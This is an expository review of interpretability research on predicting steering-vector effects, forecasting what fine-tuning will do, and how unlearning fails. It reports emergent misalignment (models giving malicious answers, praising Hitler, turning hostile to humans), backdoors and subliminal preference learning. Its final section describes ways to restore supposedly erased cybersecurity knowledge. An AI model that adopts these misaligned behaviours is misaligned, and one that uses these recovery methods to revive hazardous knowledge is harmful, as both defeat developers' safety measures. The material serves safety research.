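A model's behaviour might also reveal something about its activations. This would be useful for studying closed models, whose activations outside researchers cannot see. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns and more than 17.5 million trials.

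The study used two tasks from psychology. In the forced-choice task, the model saw a noun and 16 other nouns, and picked the two most related to it. Over 313 trials, each noun appeared with every other noun exactly once. In the free-association task, the model saw a noun and wrote five words that came to mind. The researchers repeated this 126 times for each noun.

The responses to each noun form a row of counts. After adjusting for words that the model chose often in general, the researchers measured the similarity of two nouns by the cosine between their rows:

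S(i, j) = (b_i · b_j) / (‖b_i‖ ‖b_j‖)

If a model tends to choose the same words for "dog" and "wolf", those two nouns have a high similarity. The researchers compared these similarities with the cosines between the model's activations for the same nouns. The table shows the correlation over 500,000 noun pairs, averaged over models, layers and ways of presenting the nouns.

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with the model's activations |
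|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText word vectors | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Forced choice worked much better than free association, probably because it compares every noun with the same set of words. In free association, a model might answer "leash" for "dog" and "forest" for "wolf", so related nouns can share few responses. How much we can learn about geometry from behaviour therefore depends heavily on the task.

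Schiekiera and colleagues say that forced choice recovers about 58% of the agreement achieved by the other models' activations, based on the ratio of the two correlations. It recovers about a third if agreement is measured by variance explained, the square of the correlation (0.18 compared with 0.55).

The researchers also tested how much behaviour improves predictions made from other sources. They fitted a regression on 80% of the nouns and predicted the similarities among the rest. With the other models' activations, FastText and BERT as predictors, the average R² was 0.569. Adding both kinds of behaviour raised it only to 0.587. The gain was much larger in some cases, reaching 0.159 for Gemma 2 9B when the researchers averaged its activations over natural sentences.

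Language models agree closely on which texts are similar, so researchers estimating how a closed model arranges common nouns would do better to start with the activations of several open models and refine the estimate with forced-choice answers. This may not work for features peculiar to one model, such as a hidden behaviour added by fine-tuning, because the other models would not share them.

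## Can the effect of editing an activation be predicted?

Researchers can use measurements taken before an edit to predict which behaviours a steering vector will shift on average and, to some extent, which other behaviours it will change. These measurements are less useful for predicting how a single answer will change or how large a side effect will be.

### Building a steering vector

Some of the edits described so far used directions from probes or from edited text descriptions. Most steering vectors instead come from contrasting pairs of examples. In a common method called contrastive activation addition, each pair consists of one question with two different answers. If the target behaviour is accepting changes to one's goals, the question might ask whether the model agrees to a new goal, with option A for consent and option B for refusal. The researcher runs the model on both versions,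 records the activation at the answer token in one layer, and averages the differences:

s = (1/N) Σ_i [a(x_i, y_i⁺) − a(x_i, y_i⁻)]

Here x_i is the question, y_i⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, y_i⁻ is the one that does not, and a is the recorded activation. When the model answers a new question, the researcher adds λs to the activation at the same layer, where the multiplier λ sets the strength of the edit. At λ = 1, the edit moves the average activation for the unwanted answer onto the average for the wanted one, but individual activations can still end up far from where they should be.

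### How often steering backfires

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this method on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's personality and attitudes. For each dataset they built a vector from 250 pairs, added it at layer 13, and tested it on 500 other questions. They measured how much it changed the gap between the scores of the two answers:

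Δm = [score(y⁺) − score(y⁻)] with steering − [score(y⁺) − score(y⁻)] without steering

All seven kinds of training prompt tested, some with added instructions or worked examples, raised the average gap, but between 29% and 43% of samples moved the wrong way, depending on the kind of prompt. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual datasets. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would probably push about half the samples the wrong way. A wrong-way shift doesn't always change the answer, because the model may already have strongly preferred one option.

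Changing the training prompts did not make steering reliable. Vectors for the same behaviour worked about equally well when they came from different kinds of prompt, even though their cosine similarities were as low as 0.07. In a thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) adds that datasets that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt were usually hard to steer with the others. Individual questions were much less consistent, so it is easier to predict whether a behaviour can be steered than whether steering will work on a particular question.

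### Agreement among the training pairs

Braun and colleagues' main predictor of an edit's effect is how closely the differences between paired activations point in the same direction. Two small sets of differences, all of length 5, show why this matters.

| | Agreeing set | Scattered set |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | (5, 0), (4, 3), (4, −3) | (5, 0), (3, 4), (−3, −4) |
| Steering vector (their average) | (4.33, 0) | (1.67, 0) |
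| Cosine of each difference with the vector | 1, 0.8, 0.8 | 1, 0.6, −0.6 |
| Average cosine | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Average length of the differences ÷ length of the vector | 1.15 | 3 |

In the scattered set, two differences cancel out and leave a short vector. The third pair has a negative cosine, so adding the vector moves its activation away from the wanted answer.

Among the 36 datasets, those with a higher average cosine tended to have larger steering effects and fewer samples that steering moved the wrong way. Braun found that the ratio in the last row of the table was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, these ratios would mean average cosines of about 0.5 and below 0.25. The differences were therefore fairly scattered even for the most steerable behaviours.

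The link with effect size is partly due to vector length, because a scattered set produces a shorter vector and so a smaller edit at λ = 1. Length can't easily explain the samples that moved in the wrong direction, since making a small edit smaller changes the size of its effect but not the direction.

Agreement was also a poor guide to which training prompts to use. Adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour made the differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors did not work clearly better. Every pair then contained the same contrast between two instructions, so the differences could agree because of that contrast without capturing how the model represents the behaviour. The study covers only one model and has no simpler predictor as a baseline.

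### Separation between the examples

A second way to judge the training examples is to ask how well the two groups of activations separate. Braun and colleagues project them onto the line through the two group averages and compute

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group along the line. The groups overlapped in the datasets that were hardest to steer. But Braun found that a logistic regression probe could separate even these groups with little overlap, by using a different direction, so here too a behaviour could be readable but hard to steer.

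Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested separation more widely, on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. Their signal-to-noise ratio uses the spread in every dimension:

SNR = ‖s‖² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative ones)

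They computed the ratio on half of each dataset and tested steering on the other half. They measured success by the slope of the average score gap as λ increased. The correlation between the ratio and this slope was 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. Pooled across models, it was still 0.74 after they controlled for differences between datasets or between layers. Agreement among the pairs predicted the slope nearly as well. Two other, more complicated descriptions of the activations' geometry did worse, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.76 and 0.16 to 0.39.

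To find out what the ratio measures, they generated artificial activations with a known target direction, mixed with many other features. The ratio closely tracked how well the steering vector matched the target direction (rank correlation 0.91) and was only weakly related to how many other features were active (−0.33). Good separation may predict successful steering because it shows that averaging has found the right direction. However, the artificial data always contained a target direction, but a real behaviour may not have one.

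Vector length complicates this result too. A longer vector raises the ratio, and it also tends to steepen the slope because each unit of λ adds a larger push. On the personality datasets, the ratio predicted steering better than squared length alone in most models, so length doesn't fully explain the result. But the slope is an average, and steering can still have the opposite of the intended effect on many questions in a dataset with a steep slope.

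### When no single push is right

Adding a fixed vector fails when the right step depends on the starting point, as it does on the circle of months. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and January is at (1, 0). Moving from January to February takes a step of (−0.13, 0.50), while moving from July to August takes the opposite step, (0.13, −0.50). The twelve steps cancel out, so the steering vector for "one month later" is zero. Rotating by 30 degrees would work for every month, but adding a fixed vector can't produce that rotation for any value of λ.

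Braun suggests that steering is unreliable because a fixed shift is too simple for many behaviours. The scattered differences fit this explanation but don't establish it, since poorly chosen examples would also produce scatter. The experiments used only fixed shifts. A better test would be whether an edit that depends on the input succeeds on the same datasets.

### Alignment with the output

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, looks at the output layer instead of the training pairs. The method takes an activation from layer ℓ and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix W_U, as if ℓ were the last layer. Researchers call this the logit lens. The linear accessibility of a concept is the share of prompts for which the correct token t_i then has the highest score:

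A_lin(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ_i [top token of W_U · norm(h_i) = t_i]

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The measure needs no training. It should predict the effect of steering because adding a direction d to the activation changes the output scores by roughly W_U · norm(d). If the target token scores highly in that product, steering should make it more likely.

Billa tested 24 families of concepts, each with two possible answers, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood. In five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, a family's peak accessibility across layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. For instance, Europe and Asia had a peak of 0.41 in Gemma 2 2B, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by up to 0.20. Ancient and modern had a peak of zero, and steering them had no effect. Accessibility in Qwen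 1.5B also predicted steering effects in Llama 8B, with a correlation of 0.85.

One baseline, the common practice of steering at the middle layer, had almost no effect on five other tasks in Gemma 2 2B. Another was to steer at the layer where a trained probe was most accurate. On a task about continuing sequences, such as the days of the week, steering at that layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the layer with the highest accessibility. The probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, so its accuracy was little help in choosing where to steer.

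The high correlations come partly from concepts with accessibility and steering effects both close to zero. Among families with a peak accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Each of these correlations is based on only 9 to 14 families. Accessibility can also mispredict the effect of steering for a particular concept. Even and odd had a peak accessibility of 0.27 in Gemma, but steering hardly worked because the steering direction did not favour the token "odd", which ranked below 13,000th.

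Billa attributes some failures to non-linear encoding, because a small neural network could recover concepts at layers where accessibility was zero. But the linear probe could also distinguish the target answers from the others at those layers, so low accessibility shows that a concept isn't aligned with the output layer, not that it is encoded non-linearly.

The method so far covers only one-token answers, and many behaviours, such as flattery, can't be captured by a single token. It may also be better at predicting whether an edit will promote a word than whether it will change what the model treats as true. When Billa steered Gemma from London towards Paris, Gemma completed "The capital of England is" with "Paris, the capital of France is Paris".

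### Forecasts for a single prompt

The predictors above apply to a whole behaviour or concept. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, forecast the outcome for one prompt at one strength. They generated 1.4 million steered responses from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and up to 45 strengths. A language model sorted the responses into three outcomes:

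- Understeering: the concept is missing.
- Success: the response shows the concept and still answers the prompt.
- Oversteering: the response no longer answers the prompt coherently.

Only 11% to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. These averages include attempts at strengths that were far too weak or too strong, so they understate how often a well-chosen strength succeeds. The best range of strengths differed greatly between concepts. Formatting and wording, such as writing in capitals, were harder to steer than tone or persona.

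Fan and colleagues forecast an outcome by letting the steered model write up to six tokens, then running the same tokens through the model without steering. They compare the two sets of activations at several layers, for example by measuring how closely the difference between them still points along the steering vector. A set of decision trees then predicts the outcome from these measurements, the vector's length and the steering strength. The table shows the results for vectors built from average differences. The score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the three outcomes and averages the results. A perfect score is 1.

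| Model | Known concepts, all measurements | Known concepts, length and strength only | New concepts, all measurements | New concepts, length and strength only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

For known concepts in Llama, adding the activations to the vector's length and strength barely improved the predictions. For new concepts, it raised the score by 0.08 to 0.17. A linear probe on a single steered activation was competitive on known concepts if the researchers chose the best token and layer, but its score fell by 0.09 to 0.13 on new ones.

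Oversteering was the easiest outcome to predict. Between 20% and 37% of successes were wrongly forecast as understeering, so the forecasts are weakest at the boundary between understeering and success, where someone looking for the lowest strength that works most needs them to be accurate. Even so, trying up to 20 strengths in an order based on the forecasts achieved about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

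The method does not explain why edits work over a wide range of strengths for some concepts but only a narrow range for others. It also requires running the edited model for a few tokens, so it detects early signs of the outcome rather than predicting it from the unedited model.

### Side effects

A vector that produces the intended behaviour may damage the rest of the response. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 with steering, compared with about 88 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt. Steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits, but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires factual knowledge. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared several steering methods with prompting on two models. No method had a stronger target effect than prompting without also causing more side effects, and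 stronger edits generally increased both the target effect and the side effects.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others. The study covered 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and refusal, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B. A language model scored every response for all 67 on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours tested showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points. Much of the variation followed one pattern, in which responses became more elaborate or more terse.

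Researchers often check for side effects by measuring the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. Ong and colleagues found that the best version of this check explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while side effects often are not. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A vector with low similarity to the refusal direction may still affect refusals.

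Their own forecast treats the two behaviours differently:

predicted effect of steering i on j = (W v_i) · r_j

Here v_i is the steering vector for behaviour i, and r_j is the direction of a probe that detects behaviour j a few layers later. The matrix W estimates how the effect of adding v_i changes between the two layers. Ong and colleagues fitted W and the probes on ordinary, unsteered responses. Among the 10% of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing whichever change was more common was right in 50% to 58% of cases.

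The method predicted the size of an effect less accurately than a simple average of how strongly other steering vectors had changed the same behaviour, although that average requires measuring those effects first. Replacing the predicted push with the real one improved the forecasts only modestly, which suggests that most of the error came from the probes. The scores are also uncertain. A second language model largely agreed with the first, but human ratings reproduced the first model's ordering for only four of 15 behaviours.

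Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, studied edits that add the direction of a single sparse autoencoder feature to an activation. The effects of such an edit should spread widely if this direction overlaps with directions that many later features are sensitive to. Duan used indirect measures that take less computation than calculating these overlaps would, such as how close a feature's direction is to others in the dictionary and which features are active at the same time.

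In tests on 300 features in each of four models, these clues predicted side effects better than how often or how strongly a feature was active. The most useful clue differed between models. The benefit of choosing features by their predicted side effects also varied. In GPT-2 small, the chosen features had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer other features. Only the gain in consistency was clear in Pythia 70M, and only the reduction in disturbance was clear in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers would therefore need to measure some side effects in each new model before relying on these predictions.

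## Can internal representations show what further training will do?

Internal representations can show part of what further training will do. Activations recorded before fine-tuning help predict which questions a model will later answer harmfully, and whether a dataset will strengthen a trait such as flattery. But such forecasts have missed some very large changes. After training, it is easier to work out from activations what the model learned.

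### A result that surprised researchers

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. The model then gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. The researchers found this by accident while studying whether models can describe themselves. The model rated its own alignment at only 40 out of 100.

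According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the research team asked AI safety researchers before publication to rate how surprising various experimental results were. The respondents rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. This suggests that few experts would have predicted them, although a rating of surprise isn't a forecast.

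The controls show that reading the training data is not enough to predict its effect. Training on secure code written for the same prompts caused no misalignment. Training on the same insecure code also caused none when the users in the data said they wanted it for educational purposes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answers to the same chemistry questions from an online forum. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, and the lowest-voted answers caused more.

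### Persona vectors

Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers proposed using persona vectors to screen data before training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a trait, such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination (making things up). To find one, researchers have the model answer questions under opposed system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one pair that *Steering at the Source* (2026) lists for evil, one prompt asks for answers that show malice and the other asks for ethical and helpful ones. Like other steering vectors, the persona vector v is a difference between average activations, in this case those under the two kinds of prompt.

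To screen a dataset, they compare each training answer y_i with the answer ŷ_i that the model would give to the same prompt x_i without further training. The projection difference is

ΔP = (1/N) Σ_i [a(x_i, y_i) − a(x_i, ŷ_i)] · v / ‖v‖

where a is the activation at one layer. Suppose the training answers have an average value of 5 along the evil direction. If the model's own answers average 1, then ΔP is 4, and training should make the model more evil. If the prompts ask for a villain's dialogue, the model's own answers may also average 5. ΔP is then zero, because the data would not push the model any further in that direction.

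Across eight datasets, fine-tuning increased the trait more when the projection was higher, and VentureBeat describes the measure as highly predictive. But eight datasets is a small sample, and the method covers only traits for which someone has already built a vector. To predict Betley and colleagues' result, a researcher would have had to suspect that training on insecure code could affect a trait like evil.

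Persona vectors may work because these directions exist long before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from early pretraining checkpoints still steered the same four traits in the finished chat model, OLMo 3 7B.

### Does fine-tuning bring out an existing persona?

OpenAI researchers also attributed emergent misalignment to personas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compared sparse autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature that controlled the misalignment more strongly than any other.

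*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) looked for such a structure in Qwen2.5 14B before fine-tuning. The model was given the same answer after text describing the speaker as either reckless or careful, so any difference in activations came from the description. The main directions of this difference had an overlap score of 0.51 across four unrelated domains, including code, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

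Nadaf then removed these directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But removing Nadaf's directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked much of what the data taught, not only the spread to other topics.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes that there is one general direction for misalignment. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions learned from bad medical and risky financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but the medical direction was unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

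The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Nadaf used misaligned models from earlier work that had all been trained on bad advice, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions among such models. Format seems to matter as much as topic. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

### Which questions will go wrong?

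Li and colleagues also made a forecast from the original model's activations. They averaged the activations for all the training prompts to get a centre μ, and measured how far each new prompt p was from it:

distance = 1 − cos(a(p), μ)

They expected more harmful answers to prompts closer to the centre. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, with models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07, so the models had not already been giving more harmful answers to the nearby prompts.

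The correlation is between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides much of the variation between individual prompts. It also comes from the best layer for each model. In three of the four datasets, the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which may have given the model more room for a harmful answer. The comparison with the original model doesn't show whether the wording of the prompts would have predicted harmfulness equally well.

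A more basic limit is that this distance depends only on the prompts. Secure and insecure code with the same prompts would get the same forecast, although only the insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned. The distance can indicate where any misalignment will appear, but not whether a dataset will cause it.

The forecast also failed when Li and colleagues changed the prompts without changing their meaning. The table shows rank correlations with harmfulness, which should be strongly negative for a useful distance and strongly positive for a useful direction.

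| Model and training data | Change to the prompt | Distance | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, medical advice | Random tokens added | −0.06 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, medical advice | Paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | Random tokens added | −0.10 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, insecure code | Random tokens added | −0.12 | 0.75 |
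| Qwen3.5 27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The fitted direction did better, but the researchers fitted it to harmfulness scores from the fine-tuned model. It predicts how a misaligned model will answer new prompts, so researchers can't use it to predict misalignment before training. The same is true of a regression by Zhang and colleagues, which used activations recorded before fine-tuning to explain 20% to 50% of the variation in later alignment scores.

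Nadaf tried to forecast the effects of training from its first step. For each question, the method calculates how much that step would raise the probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. The results correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change after up to 375 steps. Most of the correlation arose because the probabilities for some questions move easily under any training. The method also predicted a slightly larger shift towards misalignment from a step on harmless chat data than from a step on insecure code.

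The first step also favoured misalignment more for insecure code than for the educational version, but this forecast got the order of the two datasets wrong. After training, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

Prediction is difficult partly because the outcome is hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers. In the study by Li and colleagues, the rank correlation between human and judge-model scores was only 0.60.

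### Simulating training with an average activation

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the size of a change. They averaged the original model's activations at the last token of each training example to get a vector h, then added it to the activations while the model answered test questions:

ã = a + αh

The method treats the dataset as a steering vector and uses about a fifth as much computation as fine-tuning. The researchers used examples that seemed unrelated to a preference but could still teach it, which is called subliminal learning. The table shows how often Qwen3 14B named each favourite.

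| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close, but the method missed nearly all of the increase for Reagan and predicted the wrong direction for New York. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also made the model stop naming New York, so that change did not come from the hidden preference in the data.

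Even the close predictions overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers tried values of α from 0 to 8 and kept the best result. A forecast would have to fix α before anyone knew the outcome. In a separate test on Reagan with strengths up to 3, no setting raised the rate above 21.4%, and the highest strengths produced repetitive nonsense. Adding one vector apparently can't reproduce the effect of training the weights on thousands of examples.

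### A baseline that reads only the data

Forecasts from activations should be compared with forecasts from the training text. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a failure such as deception. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure.

Language models that only read a sample of the data did poorly, with the best reaching an AUROC of 0.653. Models forecasting the effects of their own training did worse than chance. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.801 on new datasets and on models stronger than those used for fitting. It uses an AI agent to inspect the dataset and write a report, and a language model then uses the report to rate how consistently and how broadly the data encourage misbehaviour. A regression combines these ratings with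 how common the failure is in general and how often the model already shows it.

Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect behaviour in open conversation. Removing the training examples their method flagged usually helped models do better on such questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear. The method doesn't need access to activations, so a forecast from activations would have to perform better to justify the extra access.

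### Traces left by training

After training, researchers can often recover the topic of the data from activations on text that has nothing to do with it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that runs the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. For each of the first five token positions j, it computes

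δ_j = average of [h_fine-tuned − h_original]

in the middle layer. The researchers then translate δ_j into words, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations and see what the model writes. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". Another model had acquired a fondness for cats from lists of numbers. When the researchers steered it with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

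The study covered 33 models fine-tuned from seven others with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

This method can only be used after training, because it needs the finished model as well as the original. It reveals what the training data were about more directly than how the model will behave. For example, finding that a model had learned from financial advice would not by itself show that it had become hostile to humans.

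The traces also depend on how narrow the training was. They seem to arise because all the examples share a topic, and the model learns to favour that topic in every context. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the data mostly removed them, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well. Fine-tuning on varied data may therefore leave no such traces.

Large changes in activations don't necessarily show where the new behaviour comes from. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the layers that changed most were largely unrelated to the layers containing the components that drove performance on the new task.

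### Reused neurons and hidden knowledge

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning, including in models with emergent misalignment, subliminally learned preferences or backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a trigger). They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining. If neurons are as easy to interpret as some researchers now argue, a list of the neurons' functions could show which ones further training could reuse, but it would not show which ones a particular dataset will strengthen.

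They also examined unlearning, further training meant to erase hazardous knowledge, and concluded that most methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, gives the main figures. The researchers tested the models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Some models scored close to 25%, the level of guessing, when they had to choose a letter. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions whose answers they had known before unlearning.

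Some unlearning methods work like a backdoor, disrupting the model's computation when the text is about cybersecurity. Others let the model work out the answer but then suppress it in the last layers. In several models with about 460,000 neurons each, resetting a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the right answers rank first again. For two methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

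Hidden knowledge can also return without access to the model's internals. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which information that seemed forgotten on standard tests looked less securely removed when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts.

Further training can also bring back knowledge that a model was trained to forget. In a 2024 experiment, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts the models had supposedly forgotten. Accuracy on other forgotten facts, which the models could not have inferred from the first set, recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. If a model still ranks the right answers first, a developer should therefore expect that a little further training could restore them.
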